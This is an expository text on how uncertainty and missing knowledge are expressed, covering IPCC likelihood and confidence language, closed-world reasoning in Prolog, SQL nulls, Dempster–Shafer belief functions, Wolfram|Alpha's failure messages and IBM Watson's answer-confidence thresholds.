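"Unlikely" describes the probability of an outcome, and an author needs good evidence to use it, while "low confidence" rates the evidence itself. If a flood is unlikely, its absence is likely, with a probability of at least about two thirds. But an author with low confidence that a flood will happen may have equally low confidence that it won't.

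The IPCC's statements on hurricanes show how easily a reader can confuse the two. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "more likely than not" (a probability above 50%) that people had contributed to the increase in intense tropical storms seen in some regions since 1970. In a later special report it had "low confidence" in that link, as Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues note in *Climate change prediction* (2013). The IPCC was no longer giving a probability, so someone who takes "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" will wrongly think that it changed its mind and now mostly blames nature.

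For the same reason, the guidance note forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A gambler who has tested a coin thousands of times and one who has never seen it might both say fifty-fifty, but the IPCC's rules would allow only the first to say it. A question-answering system that reports "50%" for every question it has no information about makes the second gambler's mistake.

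The distinction matters to people who make decisions. Suppose a council hears that a flood costing 200 million euros has a 5% probability. It can multiply the two and compare the result, 10 million euros, with the price of a wall. If it hears that scientists have low confidence in any estimate of the flood, it can't do this calculation, but it could still choose a wall that engineers can raise later.

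Likelihood statements can also be well or badly calibrated. If the IPCC calls a hundred independent outcomes "likely", at least about 66 of them should happen, although checking projections to 2100 will take decades. The same check does not work for confidence levels, because Mastrandrea and colleagues say explicitly that they are not probabilities. The "high confidence" that Sundvor attaches to a halt in warming at net zero therefore describes how well supported that finding is, and should not be translated into 80% or 90%.

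Readers also can't learn much from IPCC confidence levels about what the authors left out. Under the note, authors should present findings with low or very low confidence only on matters of major concern. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collects 8,094 graded statements from the Sixth Assessment to test language models, but omits the "very low" category because the reports hardly ever use it. So most of what the IPCC knows very little about gets no label. A program that searches the reports for such a topic and finds nothing can't determine whether the evidence is poor or the authors never looked.

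### Blank regions and a two-metre rise

The Sixth Assessment's physical science volume, published in 2021, marks gaps more visibly. Its summary includes three maps of observed changes in hot extremes, heavy rain and drought since the 1950s, with each inhabited region shown as a hexagon. The IPCC colours a hexagon only if it has at least medium confidence in the change. Stripes mean low agreement on the type of change, and plain grey means that limited data or literature prevented an assessment.

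A single label such as "unknown" would have hidden the fact that striped and grey regions need different remedies. In a striped region, somebody has to work out why the studies disagree. A grey region has few studies, so somebody has to install rain gauges, find old weather records or analyse the records that already exist.

The grey areas cover much of the poorer world. *UN climate report comprehensive, but regional gaps persist* (2021) reports that hot extremes have clearly increased almost everywhere, but the rain and drought maps are nearly blank for South America, Africa and the Pacific islands. Only one of South America's seven regions has reliable data on rain, and only one, a different region, has enough data on drought. Some of these places are among the most vulnerable to the changes the maps are meant to show.

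A grey hexagon can reflect a gap in the IPCC's knowledge rather than insufficient evidence. The IPCC assesses published literature, and a national weather office may have decades of rainfall records that no scientist has written up. The hexagons also describe whole regions, and according to the caption, an assessment of a smaller area could come out differently. When a person in a grey region asks about the local river, the system should search for local records before answering "insufficient data".

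The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2021) gives separate figures for the sea level rise that is likely and the rise that cannot be ruled out. Under very high emissions, the "likely" rise by 2100 is 0.63 to 1.01 metres. A rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 cannot be ruled out, because of "deep uncertainty" about the ice sheets. Uncertainty is deep when experts cannot agree on a single probability distribution for the outcome. In the summary's graph of future sea level, a dashed line far above the shaded ranges shows this possibility.

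This solves much of the 2007 problem. A planner who copies figures from the report will now find a high one too, and the dashed line shows that it has a different status from the range. The IPCC gives the 2 metres with low confidence, which again does not tell readers how likely such a rise is. Unfortunately, the caption also describes the ice processes behind the dashed line as "low-likelihood, high-impact", which sounds like the estimate of likelihood that the IPCC declined to give. The experts presumably think such a rise improbable, but a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in ten or one in a thousand.

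The IPCC took a long time to get this far. Geologists had known for decades that the sea sometimes rose several metres in a century in the distant past. But its earlier teams trusted models of ice physics more than the geological evidence, and the models could not produce such a rise.

### How the public reads the likelihood terms

This grading is useful only if readers understand the words. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this in a series of experiments with sentences from the 2007 report.

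In the first study, published in 2009, 223 volunteers read sentences containing terms such as "very likely" and "unlikely", and estimated what probability the authors had in mind. Some had only the sentences. Others could also look at the IPCC's table of terms and percentages. For the rest, the researchers printed the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

People interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even when they had the table. They took "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% thinks there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the IPCC means at most 10%.

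The researchers repeated the experiment with a national sample of Americans and found that people's interpretations also depended on their politics and their views on climate change. Two people could read the same sentence differently, each in line with what they already believed, as with Multivac's reply. Putting the numbers in the sentence helped people regardless of their views.

The largest experiment, published in 2014, used 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. It compared readers who could consult the table with readers who saw the ranges printed in the sentences. Everywhere, people's estimates showed the same pull towards 50%, and the printed ranges brought them closer to the official meaning and helped people tell the terms apart. Readers of different languages also agreed more with each other when the ranges were printed, though many people still gave estimates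 outside them.

The participants were mostly laypeople estimating probabilities in an experiment, and a minister's scientific adviser may read more carefully. Still, the remedy adds only a few characters per sentence. As with the 59 centimetres, the explanation was available to readers, but many didn't use it because it was outside the claim itself.

The IPCC still relies mainly on words to express likelihood. Mastrandrea and colleagues say there is evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Printing numbers may not solve this problem. They also point out that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest that authors report both.

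### Does the IPCC understate the danger?

The critics of the 2007 range thought it reflected a wider problem. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that an organisation that seeks consensus will tend to report the outcomes everybody expects and give less attention to the extremes, on which people disagree. In passages that Grist reprinted, the paper points out that the IPCC had alternatives to the models for estimating sea-level rise, such as extrapolating from observations or formally surveying experts.

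In a more personal version of the charge, the climate scientist James Hansen (2007) accepts that caution has merits but warns that "scientific reticence" about ice sheets could help make disasters unavoidable.

Brysse and colleagues looked for the bias in the IPCC's past projections. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year after 1990, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than in any of the models the IPCC assessed in 2007. None of the IPCC's projections at that time included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release. The reviews that Brysse and colleagues gathered found few projections that were too high; the rest were about right or too low. Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to scientists' ideal of restraint. Scientists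 who want to look objective ask for more evidence before announcing an alarming finding than a dull one.

They also found a reason scientists might fear overstating a threat more than understating it. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring, after measuring high levels of a chemical that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said that it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

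A few years before the false alarm of 1992 embarrassed NASA, scientists had made the opposite mistake and failed to warn the world of a real problem. Oppenheimer and colleagues recount that models of the ozone layer left out certain chemical reactions that most researchers had dismissed. The assessments played down this uncertainty until observers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues, who worked on the 2007 report, called the criticism misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) and denied that a rush to consensus had made them understate the risk. The summary did mention larger rises, in words. Several authors also told Brysse and colleagues that leaving out the ice was the best judgement they could make with the information available. Some simpler methods of estimating the ice loss existed, but the studies had not yet passed peer review.

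Both sides have a point. Later sea level projections were higher, as the critics expected. The bottom of the 2021 range for very high emissions, 63 centimetres, is above the top of the whole 2007 range. The two ranges use different scenarios, start dates and end dates, but these differences don't explain most of the gap. This doesn't mean the IPCC could have worked out the right number in 2007. It could, however, have printed the "10 to 20 centimetres or more" inside the table, which needed no new science.

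The case for a general bias is weaker. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had few cases to go on, and that the reviews partly used the same data. There are also counterexamples. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than occurred, and the IPCC's statements on hurricanes were if anything slightly stronger than those of a later panel of experts. A question-answering system would do better to check what each range leaves out than to add a bit to every IPCC figure to correct for the supposed caution.

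### Stated doubt as a reason to wait

Opponents of climate policy have long used the IPCC's uncertainty against it. They argue that if scientists admit they don't know, governments should wait until they do, which would make each "medium confidence" finding a reason to delay.

Governments can also use the grading system to challenge statements in a report. Delegates approve each report's summary sentence by sentence. O'Reilly's chapter in De Pryck and Hulme describes the session of July and August 2021, at which the Saudi delegation repeatedly questioned statements that lacked a grade or a number. For instance, the delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" in the sentence on human influence. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the working group, insisted that the sentence was a statement of fact. The delegates kept the word but compromised by writing that people had unequivocally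 warmed the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the "climate system".

The German delegation pushed in the other direction, asking why the authors called it "virtually certain" that the land would go on warming more than the ocean instead of stating it as a fact. The authors answered that natural swings could temporarily hide the difference, at least in the near term or at low levels of warming. That is a good answer, and it shows how the system can help authors under pressure, because they could give a reason for the grade whoever objected.

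The 2010 note allows authors to state a finding as fact, with no qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming. This is a partial defence against manufactured doubt. It matters for chatbots too, because attaching "it is likely that" to everything makes well-established physics sound like a guess.

The ice sheets are a good example of why uncertainty doesn't justify waiting. In 2007, scientists' uncertainty about them included the possibility of a much higher sea level. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC authors to describe unlikely extremes because risk depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how probable it is.

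The effect on what authors choose to leave out is harder to counter. O'Reilly cites interviews by the political scientist Scott Janzwood, which suggest that some authors leave contentious findings out of the summary because they expect a fight over them. Those findings remain in the full report, where few people look. O'Reilly adds that some research, such as Indigenous knowledge or interpretive studies of how a community copes with drought, doesn't fit the grades at all, so it may not become a "key finding" however useful it is. To outside readers, both kinds of omission look like a lack of evidence.

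### Plans for the Seventh Assessment

The IPCC is now working on its Seventh Assessment, and the amount of research has itself become a problem. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the studies cited in the first assessment amounted to about 60% of the climate research in a large database of scientific literature, while those cited in the sixth amounted to about 15%. IPCC authors may have become more selective, but they may also have missed relevant studies.

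When Al Khourdajie wrote in September 2025, the IPCC was planning a workshop on methods of assessment, with a focus on artificial intelligence. One proposed aim was to decide whether the IPCC should use AI in its work, and under what safeguards. Al Khourdajie suggests that the IPCC could build its own tools, for example to find relevant papers among thousands, or could assess AI-made reviews that others publish, as it assesses any other study. In either case, human experts would still grade the evidence. Al Khourdajie argued that the tools available then, which predate today's models, could not judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results.

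When an author team grades the evidence as "limited", readers assume that few good studies exist. If the team has seen only a fraction of the research, it may have missed good studies, and finding them could raise the grade without any new research.

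## How databases and Wolfram|Alpha handle missing facts

An IPCC author who finds few studies on a topic can write "limited evidence". A program that finds no record of a fact in a database returns a response its designers chose in advance, and many designers have chosen "no".

### When silence counts as "no"

Reiter called this policy the closed-world assumption in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977). If a program can't prove a simple positive statement from the database, it treats the statement as false.

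The assumption works well when the records are complete. A railway timetable lists every train, so a traveller who finds no departure at 3 a.m. can conclude that there isn't one. Without the assumption, the timetable would also have to state when no trains run.

Prolog, a programming language based on logic, does much the same thing through a rule called negation as failure. Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, states that a program may infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. A proof here is a chain of recorded facts and if–then rules that ends in P. Brass (2007), in *Deductive Databases and Logic Programming*, gives the example of a library database that contains a book by Lloyd and a rule that a book is available if it is not on loan. Prolog finds no proof that the book is on loan, so it reports the book as available. In ordinary logic that conclusion doesn't follow, because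 nothing in the database rules out a loan.

The librarian presumably records every loan, so the inference is safe. It is not safe for the climate question. Suppose a database contains three facts and one rule:

```
recovers(arctic_sea_ice).
recovers(rainfall).
persists(sea_level_rise).
reversible(X) :- recovers(X).
```

The last line means that anything that recovers is reversible. Given the query `reversible(warming)`, Prolog finds this rule and has to prove `recovers(warming)`. Neither of the two facts about recovery matches and there is nothing else to try, so it returns "false". A program that turns such results into sentences would print "Global warming is not reversible."

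Nothing in the database supports that sentence. Prolog would also return "false" for bananas. It returns "false" for sea-level rise too, which is right for any period people plan for, but it doesn't use the recorded fact that sea-level rise persists, because no rule refers to that fact. A user who sees only the replies can't tell which "false" answers the recorded facts support. If someone later adds the line `recovers(warming)`, the answer for warming changes to "true". In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but can't cancel existing ones.

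Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can make a database contradict itself. Suppose it records that warming is either reversible or irreversible, but not which. The program can prove neither, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the recorded statement. This can't happen in a database containing only plain facts and simple if–then rules, like the four lines above, but such a database can't express an "either–or" statement.

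An easy partial fix is to change the wording. Logicians sometimes read Prolog's "not" as "it is not known that". If a program printed "The database does not show that warming is reversible", its output would be true.

### "Unknown" in an open world

The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* contrasts the closed-world assumption with the open-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, a program does not treat its knowledge as complete, so it concludes nothing from a failed proof.

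An ontology is a formal description of the categories in a subject and how they relate. Web ontologies use the open-world assumption because anyone can publish more facts about the same things, so no single file is complete. A program that reasons over an ontology can check whether the facts imply that warming is reversible, and then whether they imply that it isn't. Here they imply neither, so the result is "unknown".

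For the program to return "no", somebody has to record a negative statement, such as "nothing that persists is reversible". With that statement added, the program still returns "unknown" for warming but returns "no" for sea-level rise, this time based on recorded evidence.

However, an open-world timetable would return "unknown" for the 3 a.m. train unless someone had stated that the list was complete. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, a review of Reiter's paper, Imielinski (1999) calls the two assumptions equally reasonable ways to interpret a database. For any particular set of records, though, one usually fits better. A designer can treat the timetable as closed and the climate findings as open, even within one system.

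An open-world "unknown" is still only a statement about the records. It doesn't distinguish a knowledge gap from insufficient evidence.

### Nulls in SQL

Most business and government databases store facts in tables, which programmers query in a language called SQL. SQL uses the marker null for a missing value. The following table might record how long parts of the climate would take to recover after the temperature came back down. The numbers are only for illustration.

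| Effect | Years to recover |
|---|---|
| Arctic sea ice | 30 |
| Sea level | 5,000 |
| Amazon rainforest | null |

SQL can't determine whether null is greater than 100, so the comparison yields a third truth value, "unknown", alongside "true" and "false". When a query combines two conditions, the result is unknown unless the other condition settles it:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
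| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| false | unknown | false | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Negating an unknown condition also gives unknown. These rules are sensible, but the last step of a query isn't, because SQL returns only the rows for which the condition is true. A query for effects that recover within 100 years returns the sea ice, and a query for effects that take longer returns the sea level. Neither returns the rainforest, whose recovery time is missing, and SQL gives no warning that it has left out a row. Someone who adds up the two results will wrongly conclude that the table covers only two effects and that half of them recover within a century.

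A null can cause a bigger error in a list. Suppose a second table lists the effects that scientists consider irreversible, and one of its entries is null. A query for all effects that are not in that list returns nothing, because SQL returns an effect only if it differs from every entry, and the comparison with null is unknown. The empty result looks as if every effect were irreversible. Programmers can avoid the problem by testing for nulls, but they have to know that the nulls are there.

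Replacing the null with an ordinary number is usually worse. TIBCO's *Null or MISSING Values*, from the manual of a reporting product, describes four records, two of them blank and the others containing 1 and 3. If the program fills the blanks with zeros, the average is 1, and if it leaves them out, the average is 2. Some data collectors enter an impossible value instead. In *Wolfram|Alpha at 10*, Wolfram (2019) recalls that his staff had to ask data suppliers whether −99 meant a missing measurement. A program that doesn't follow this convention would calculate the average of 14, 15 and −99 degrees as about −23.

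Even a correctly handled null doesn't show why the value is missing. Perhaps nobody has typed it in yet, or ecologists have an estimate that the database lacks, or nobody knows. For an extinct species, "years to recover" doesn't apply. Edgar Codd, who invented the relational model that SQL databases are based on, later proposed separate markers for a value that is missing and a value that can't exist, but standard SQL kept a single null. A database designer can add a column to record the reason.

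The Wolfram Language, on which the question-answering website Wolfram|Alpha runs, can record why a value is missing. Wolfram Research's documentation page *Missing* (2007) lists labels such as "Unknown", "NotAvailable", "NotApplicable", "Nonexistent" and "Disputed". In the climate table, "Disputed" could mark a question on which models disagree. But the language's plotting functions automatically leave out missing values, whatever their label, so a chart would not show the information that the IPCC's grey and striped hexagons preserve.

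Labels also help only if somebody chooses them carefully. Dr. Drang (2023), in *Holes in the Wolfram Knowledgebase*, asked for the seat of government of DuPage County, Illinois, and got "NotAvailable". The seat is Wheaton, according to an official state publication. The blogger reported the gap in August, and it was still there in December. The blogger also searched every state and found many counties with no recorded seat. Some, such as Kalawao County in Hawaii, have none, but most of the ordinary counties among them have one that anybody can look up. Wolfram's *Real-World Data*, a chapter of an introduction to the Wolfram Language, describes a missing value as one that "isn't known, or at least isn't in the Wolfram Knowledgebase". This description covers both facts that nobody knows and facts that are only missing from the Knowledgebase, which call for different replies.

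### Belief functions

A field is either null or filled, so a null can't express the partial support that evidence often gives an answer. The usual way to represent partial support is a probability, but a probability of 50% can come from a great deal of evidence or from none.

Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among the possible answers, while Dempster–Shafer theory can also assign some of that weight to a set of answers without favouring any one of them.

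Climate models disagree on some questions, such as whether Ireland's climate would return to its earlier state after an overshoot. Suppose the evidence gives a weight of 0.3 to "reversible" and 0.2 to "irreversible", and leaves 0.5 uncommitted. The *belief* in an answer is the weight that supports it. The answer's *plausibility* is all the weight that doesn't contradict it, including the uncommitted part.

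| Answer | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Irreversible | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |

The gap between belief and plausibility, 0.5 here, measures ignorance. For a coin that thousands of tosses have shown to be fair, the belief and plausibility of heads are both 0.5, so the gap is zero. For a coin nobody has examined, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 1.

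Weights like these can come from two unreliable sources. Suppose model A predicts a return and has a 3/8 chance of being trustworthy on this question, while model B predicts no return and has a 2/7 chance. An untrustworthy model provides no evidence either way. If the two models are independent, there are four cases:

| Trustworthy models | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 3/8 × 5/7 = 15/56 | Reversible |
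| Only B | 5/8 × 2/7 = 10/56 | Irreversible |
| Neither | 5/8 × 5/7 = 25/56 | Nothing |
| Both | 3/8 × 2/7 = 6/56 | Impossible, since they contradict each other |

Dempster's rule of combination discards the impossible case and scales up the other three until they add up to 1. The results are 15/50, 10/50 and 25/50, or 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Independence is a strong assumption for climate models, which often share code and data.

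To express this as a single probability, a system could ignore the uncommitted weight, which gives 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60% for "reversible". It could also split that weight evenly, which gives 0.3 + 0.25, or 55%. A farmer who hears "55%" can't tell that nearly half of that number comes from no evidence. A system that kept the three weights could report some support for both answers, slightly more for "reversible", with half of the weight uncommitted.

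The best-known objection to Dempster's rule concerns the contradictory cases it discards. Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy logic, imagined two doctors who examine the same patient. One gives a weight of 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The other gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as contradictory and scales the tumour's weight up to 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain.

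Defenders of the rule blame the inputs. Each doctor gave the other's favourite diagnosis a weight of exactly zero, ruling it out completely. If both were right to do so, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability, gives the same result when the two opinions count as independent evidence. The remedy is to allow for the chance that a doctor is wrong. If a tenth of each doctor's weight is left uncommitted, the rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to the tumour, with 0.05 uncommitted. That seems a reasonable summary of their disagreement.

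Zadeh still has a point, because the scaled-up result doesn't show how much the sources disagreed. Philippe Smets proposed leaving the contradictory weight in the result as a separate entry, and Ronald Yager proposed adding it to the uncommitted weight. Smets's version is more useful to a question-answering system because it keeps the two weights separate. A large contradictory weight corresponds roughly to what the IPCC calls low agreement, and a large uncommitted weight resembles limited evidence.

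Bayesian statisticians, who represent all uncertainty as probability, object to the whole approach. They argue that someone who used the beliefs as betting prices would charge 30 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if the change is reversible, and 20 cents for one that pays a euro if it is irreversible. After selling both, the seller would have taken in 50 cents and would owe a euro whatever happened. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, added that a belief of 0.3 is the probability that the evidence *proves* the answer, while a council planning a sea wall needs the probability that the answer is *true*. Bayesians can instead express ignorance by how far new evidence would move a probability. Ten heads in a row should hardly change the estimate for the coin that has been tossed thousands of times, but should change the estimate for the unexamined coin a lot.

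Shafer answers the betting argument by saying that beliefs describe how strongly the evidence supports a claim and are not prices. Smets suggested reasoning with beliefs until somebody has to act, and only then converting them into probabilities by splitting the uncommitted weight evenly. This gives the 55% above and makes the seller's two prices add up to a euro.

But the conversion depends on how people list the possibilities. If they divide "irreversible" into "stays warmer" and "becomes colder", the uncommitted 0.5 splits three ways, and "reversible" falls from 55% to 47% without any new evidence. Bayesians have the same problem when they choose a starting probability without evidence. It seems best for a system to show the range from 0.3 to 0.8, and to give a single number only when a calculation needs one, along with the assumption behind it.

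### When Wolfram|Alpha can't interpret a question

Wolfram Research launched Wolfram|Alpha in May 2009. According to Wolfram|Alpha's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system computes answers from data that its staff have selected and checked, and does not search the web.

Wolfram|Alpha has included climate data since 2010, when *Computing Climate Data from Around the Globe* listed greenhouse gas concentrations, indices of ocean conditions, and temperature reconstructions from ice cores, tree rings, corals and grape harvest dates. Many of these series go back more than a thousand years. These records of the past do not directly show whether global warming can be reversed in the future.

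Before Wolfram|Alpha can use any data, it has to translate the question into a precise expression in the Wolfram Language. Wolfram gives the example "What was the gdp of france in 1975?", which becomes an instruction to look up one property of one country for one year. According to Wolfram|Alpha's developer documentation, the program first parses the input to work out what it refers to. It then passes the result to components for different subjects, such as food, chemistry or tides, and finally formats what they produce.

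If parsing fails, the later stages never begin, and the website displays "Wolfram|Alpha doesn't know how to interpret your input." The documentation's example of such an input is "fogasdgrd masdustasn". The program hasn't looked at any data yet, so the message can't reflect how much evidence there is. If a question about reversing global warming produced this message, the user would learn only that the program couldn't turn the question into a computation.

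An earlier version of the message, "isn't sure how to compute an answer from your input", covered more cases. Wolfram|Alpha (2010) told users that it could mean either that the site had the data but didn't recognise the wording, or that it lacked the data. One user had seen the message repeatedly while trying to map the deepest point on Earth. The developers replied that their figures for maximum ocean depth had no coordinates. Oceanographers had known the location for decades, so here, too, the message reflected a gap in one system's data.

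In its first days, Wolfram|Alpha often failed to answer questions with well-known answers. Evil Genius Chronicles' *Wolfram|Alpha isn't sure what to do with your input* (2009) reports that it could not give the calories in a latte, the wavelength of ultraviolet radiation, or the calories a person burns by swimming a mile, though it could answer the same question about running.

Such a failure reveals little about the evidence. In January 2010 a user asked Wolfram|Alpha's developers for data on global warming, and they replied that they were still working on it. By June the site had the climate reconstructions, but scientists had published ice-core and tree-ring studies long before the user asked.

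Wolfram|Alpha can also make the opposite mistake and answer a different question from the one asked. When it can't interpret an input, it tries the closest input it can interpret. For instance, it reduces "kitty danger" to "kitty" and displays a notice saying so. About three years after the launch, Stephen Wolfram collected some older failures on the Wolfram|Alpha blog and wrote that the program "tries too hard to please". The site had answered "what is a plum" by describing a crater on the moon, because it had no entry for the fruit. It had answered a question about guinea pigs by reporting 86,431 pigs in the country of Guinea.

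In the same post, Wolfram announced that the site now gave complete, successful responses to more than 90% of queries, or nearly 95% counting "nearby" interpretations. Several readers asked what counted as a success. One had asked for the circumference of a circle with a given chord and height of arc, and received the general formula for a circumference. That reply raises coverage but doesn't answer the question. The program would fail in the same way if someone asked whether warming is reversible and it dropped the word "reversible" and displayed a temperature chart.

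Developers who connect their own programs to Wolfram|Alpha can get more informative failure messages than visitors to the website. In the documentation, the query "Microsoft Windows" returns a note that the topic of operating systems is under development. This reports a knowledge gap well because it names the missing subject and makes clear that the gap is in Wolfram|Alpha. A request for the ten-millionth Fibonacci number returns no answer but lists the components that ran out of time. The same request succeeds with a time limit of eight seconds instead of three.

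Wolfram|Alpha also gives developers a score from 0 to 100 that they can think of as its certainty about a result. The score is an estimate of how the result would rank against a search engine's results, so developers can't treat it as the probability that the result is correct when they set a confidence threshold.

Wolfram|Alpha's interface for language models gives less detail about failures. Its documentation lists a single error code, 501, for input that the program can't interpret and, occasionally, for topics that are restricted or not covered. A related interface for short answers also returns 501 when no result is short enough. A language model therefore can't use the code to distinguish a spelling mistake from a missing topic. The reply may contain suggested inputs, which the model can try. If they also fail, it should look for the answer elsewhere and not report the error to the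 user as a lack of evidence.

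## How IBM's Watson decided when to answer

Unlike Wolfram|Alpha, IBM's Watson had to estimate the probability that its answer was correct. IBM built it to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which players lose money for wrong answers. In February 2011 Watson beat two of the show's greatest champions on television, finishing with $77,147 to Ken Jennings's $24,000 and Brad Rutter's $21,600, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Today's language models can answer much harder questions, but Watson is still a useful example because its developers published its rule for deciding when to answer.

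For most of the game, the host reveals a clue with a dollar value, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and lets the other players try. Players who don't buzz keep their score.

### From a clue to a probability

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the system step by step. Watson had no internet access during play, so it searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. It also had databases, but it could look up the answers to fewer than 2% of the clues directly in them because the clues varied so much in subject and wording.

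Watson first analysed the wording of a clue, such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974," to work out what kind of answer it called for. It then searched its collection and extracted several hundred candidate answers from the results. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. Later steps could not recover a right answer that the search had missed.

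A quick filter reduced the list to about 100 candidates. Watson searched again for each one, adding the candidate to the search terms, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. For a clue about a man who was pardoned, one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, while one that compared who did what to whom favoured Nixon. Other programs checked places and dates. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

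Watson then merged different names for the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined each answer's scores into one confidence, an estimate of the probability that the answer was right. IBM had set the weight of each score by training Watson on questions with known answers.

Ferrucci and colleagues report precision, the share of a player's answers that are right, at different levels of coverage:

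| Player | Clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical *Jeopardy!* winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The human figures cover only the clues on which the winner buzzed first, so they aren't strictly comparable with the machine's. PIQUANT was wrong more often than right even on the few clues it was most confident about, so no confidence threshold could have made it a good player. Watson halved its error rate in about two years without answering fewer clues. On 100 clues worth a dollar each, the 2008 version would have won about $28 and the 2010 version about $49.

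Ferrucci and colleagues show the value of good confidence estimates by comparing two imaginary systems that would each get 40% of all questions right. One ranks its answers perfectly, so if it gives only the half with the highest confidence scores, 80% of those are right. The other's confidence scores carry no information, so its precision stays at 40% however few questions it answers.

### The threshold rule

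Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × L

The system should answer only if this is more than the 0 points it would get for abstaining. Rearranging gives the confidence threshold:

p > L / (1 + L)

If wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), the threshold is zero and the system should always guess. The threshold is 50% for L = 1, 75% for L = 3 and 90% for L = 9. On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, so L is 1. Watson's default threshold was accordingly close to 50%.

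*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the same rule for pattern recognition. A machine that reads printed characters, for example, can "reject" a smudged letter and leave it to a person. If the penalty is 1 for an error and t for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds t. This matches the rule above when t = 1/(1 + L), so L = 9 corresponds to t = 0.1.

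Chow's rule is optimal in that no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer items. If a system gave an answer that was 60% likely to be correct and withheld one that was 80% likely to be correct, it could swap the two and make fewer errors on average while answering the same number of questions.

The rule still leaves a trade-off between coverage and error. For example, a well-calibrated system given 100 questions might have 95% confidence on 40 of them, 80% on 20, 60% on another 20 and 20% on the last 20.

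| L | Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld | Score | Score if it answers everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 30% | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 17.5% | 4 | 52 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 16 | 36 | −20 |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | 5% | 32 | 20 | −200 |

In the last row, the system withholds 32 right answers to avoid 28 wrong ones, which is worthwhile when L = 9.

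Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often a system withholds an answer at each threshold. In the table, raising the threshold from 50% to 75% withholds 20 answers that each have a 40% chance of being wrong, which removes an expected 8 errors. This calculation doesn't require an answer key, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the probabilities.

### How the state of the game moved the threshold

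In a real game, keeping silent can also hurt a player, because an opponent may take the points. If abstaining is as bad as losing A points, the threshold falls to (L − A)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and A = 1, it is 50% instead of 75%. A system that advises people in an emergency, when "I don't know" can do harm, should therefore answer at lower confidence than under the simple rule.

Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated this effect by simulating games. Early in a game, the best threshold for a typical human player was 42 to 44%. Many of the former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought even 50% was too low, and some objected loudly. The IBM team had reasons not to go below 50%. Watson was slightly overconfident around that level, and its wrong answers there often gave away the right answer to its opponents.

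Near the end of a game, Watson calculated a new threshold for each clue based on its chance of winning the whole game. Tesauro and colleagues give the example of a final $2,000 clue with the human players at $13,000 and $6,600. Watson's threshold was 12% if it had slightly less than $13,000 and 65% if it had slightly more, because a wrong answer would then put it behind.

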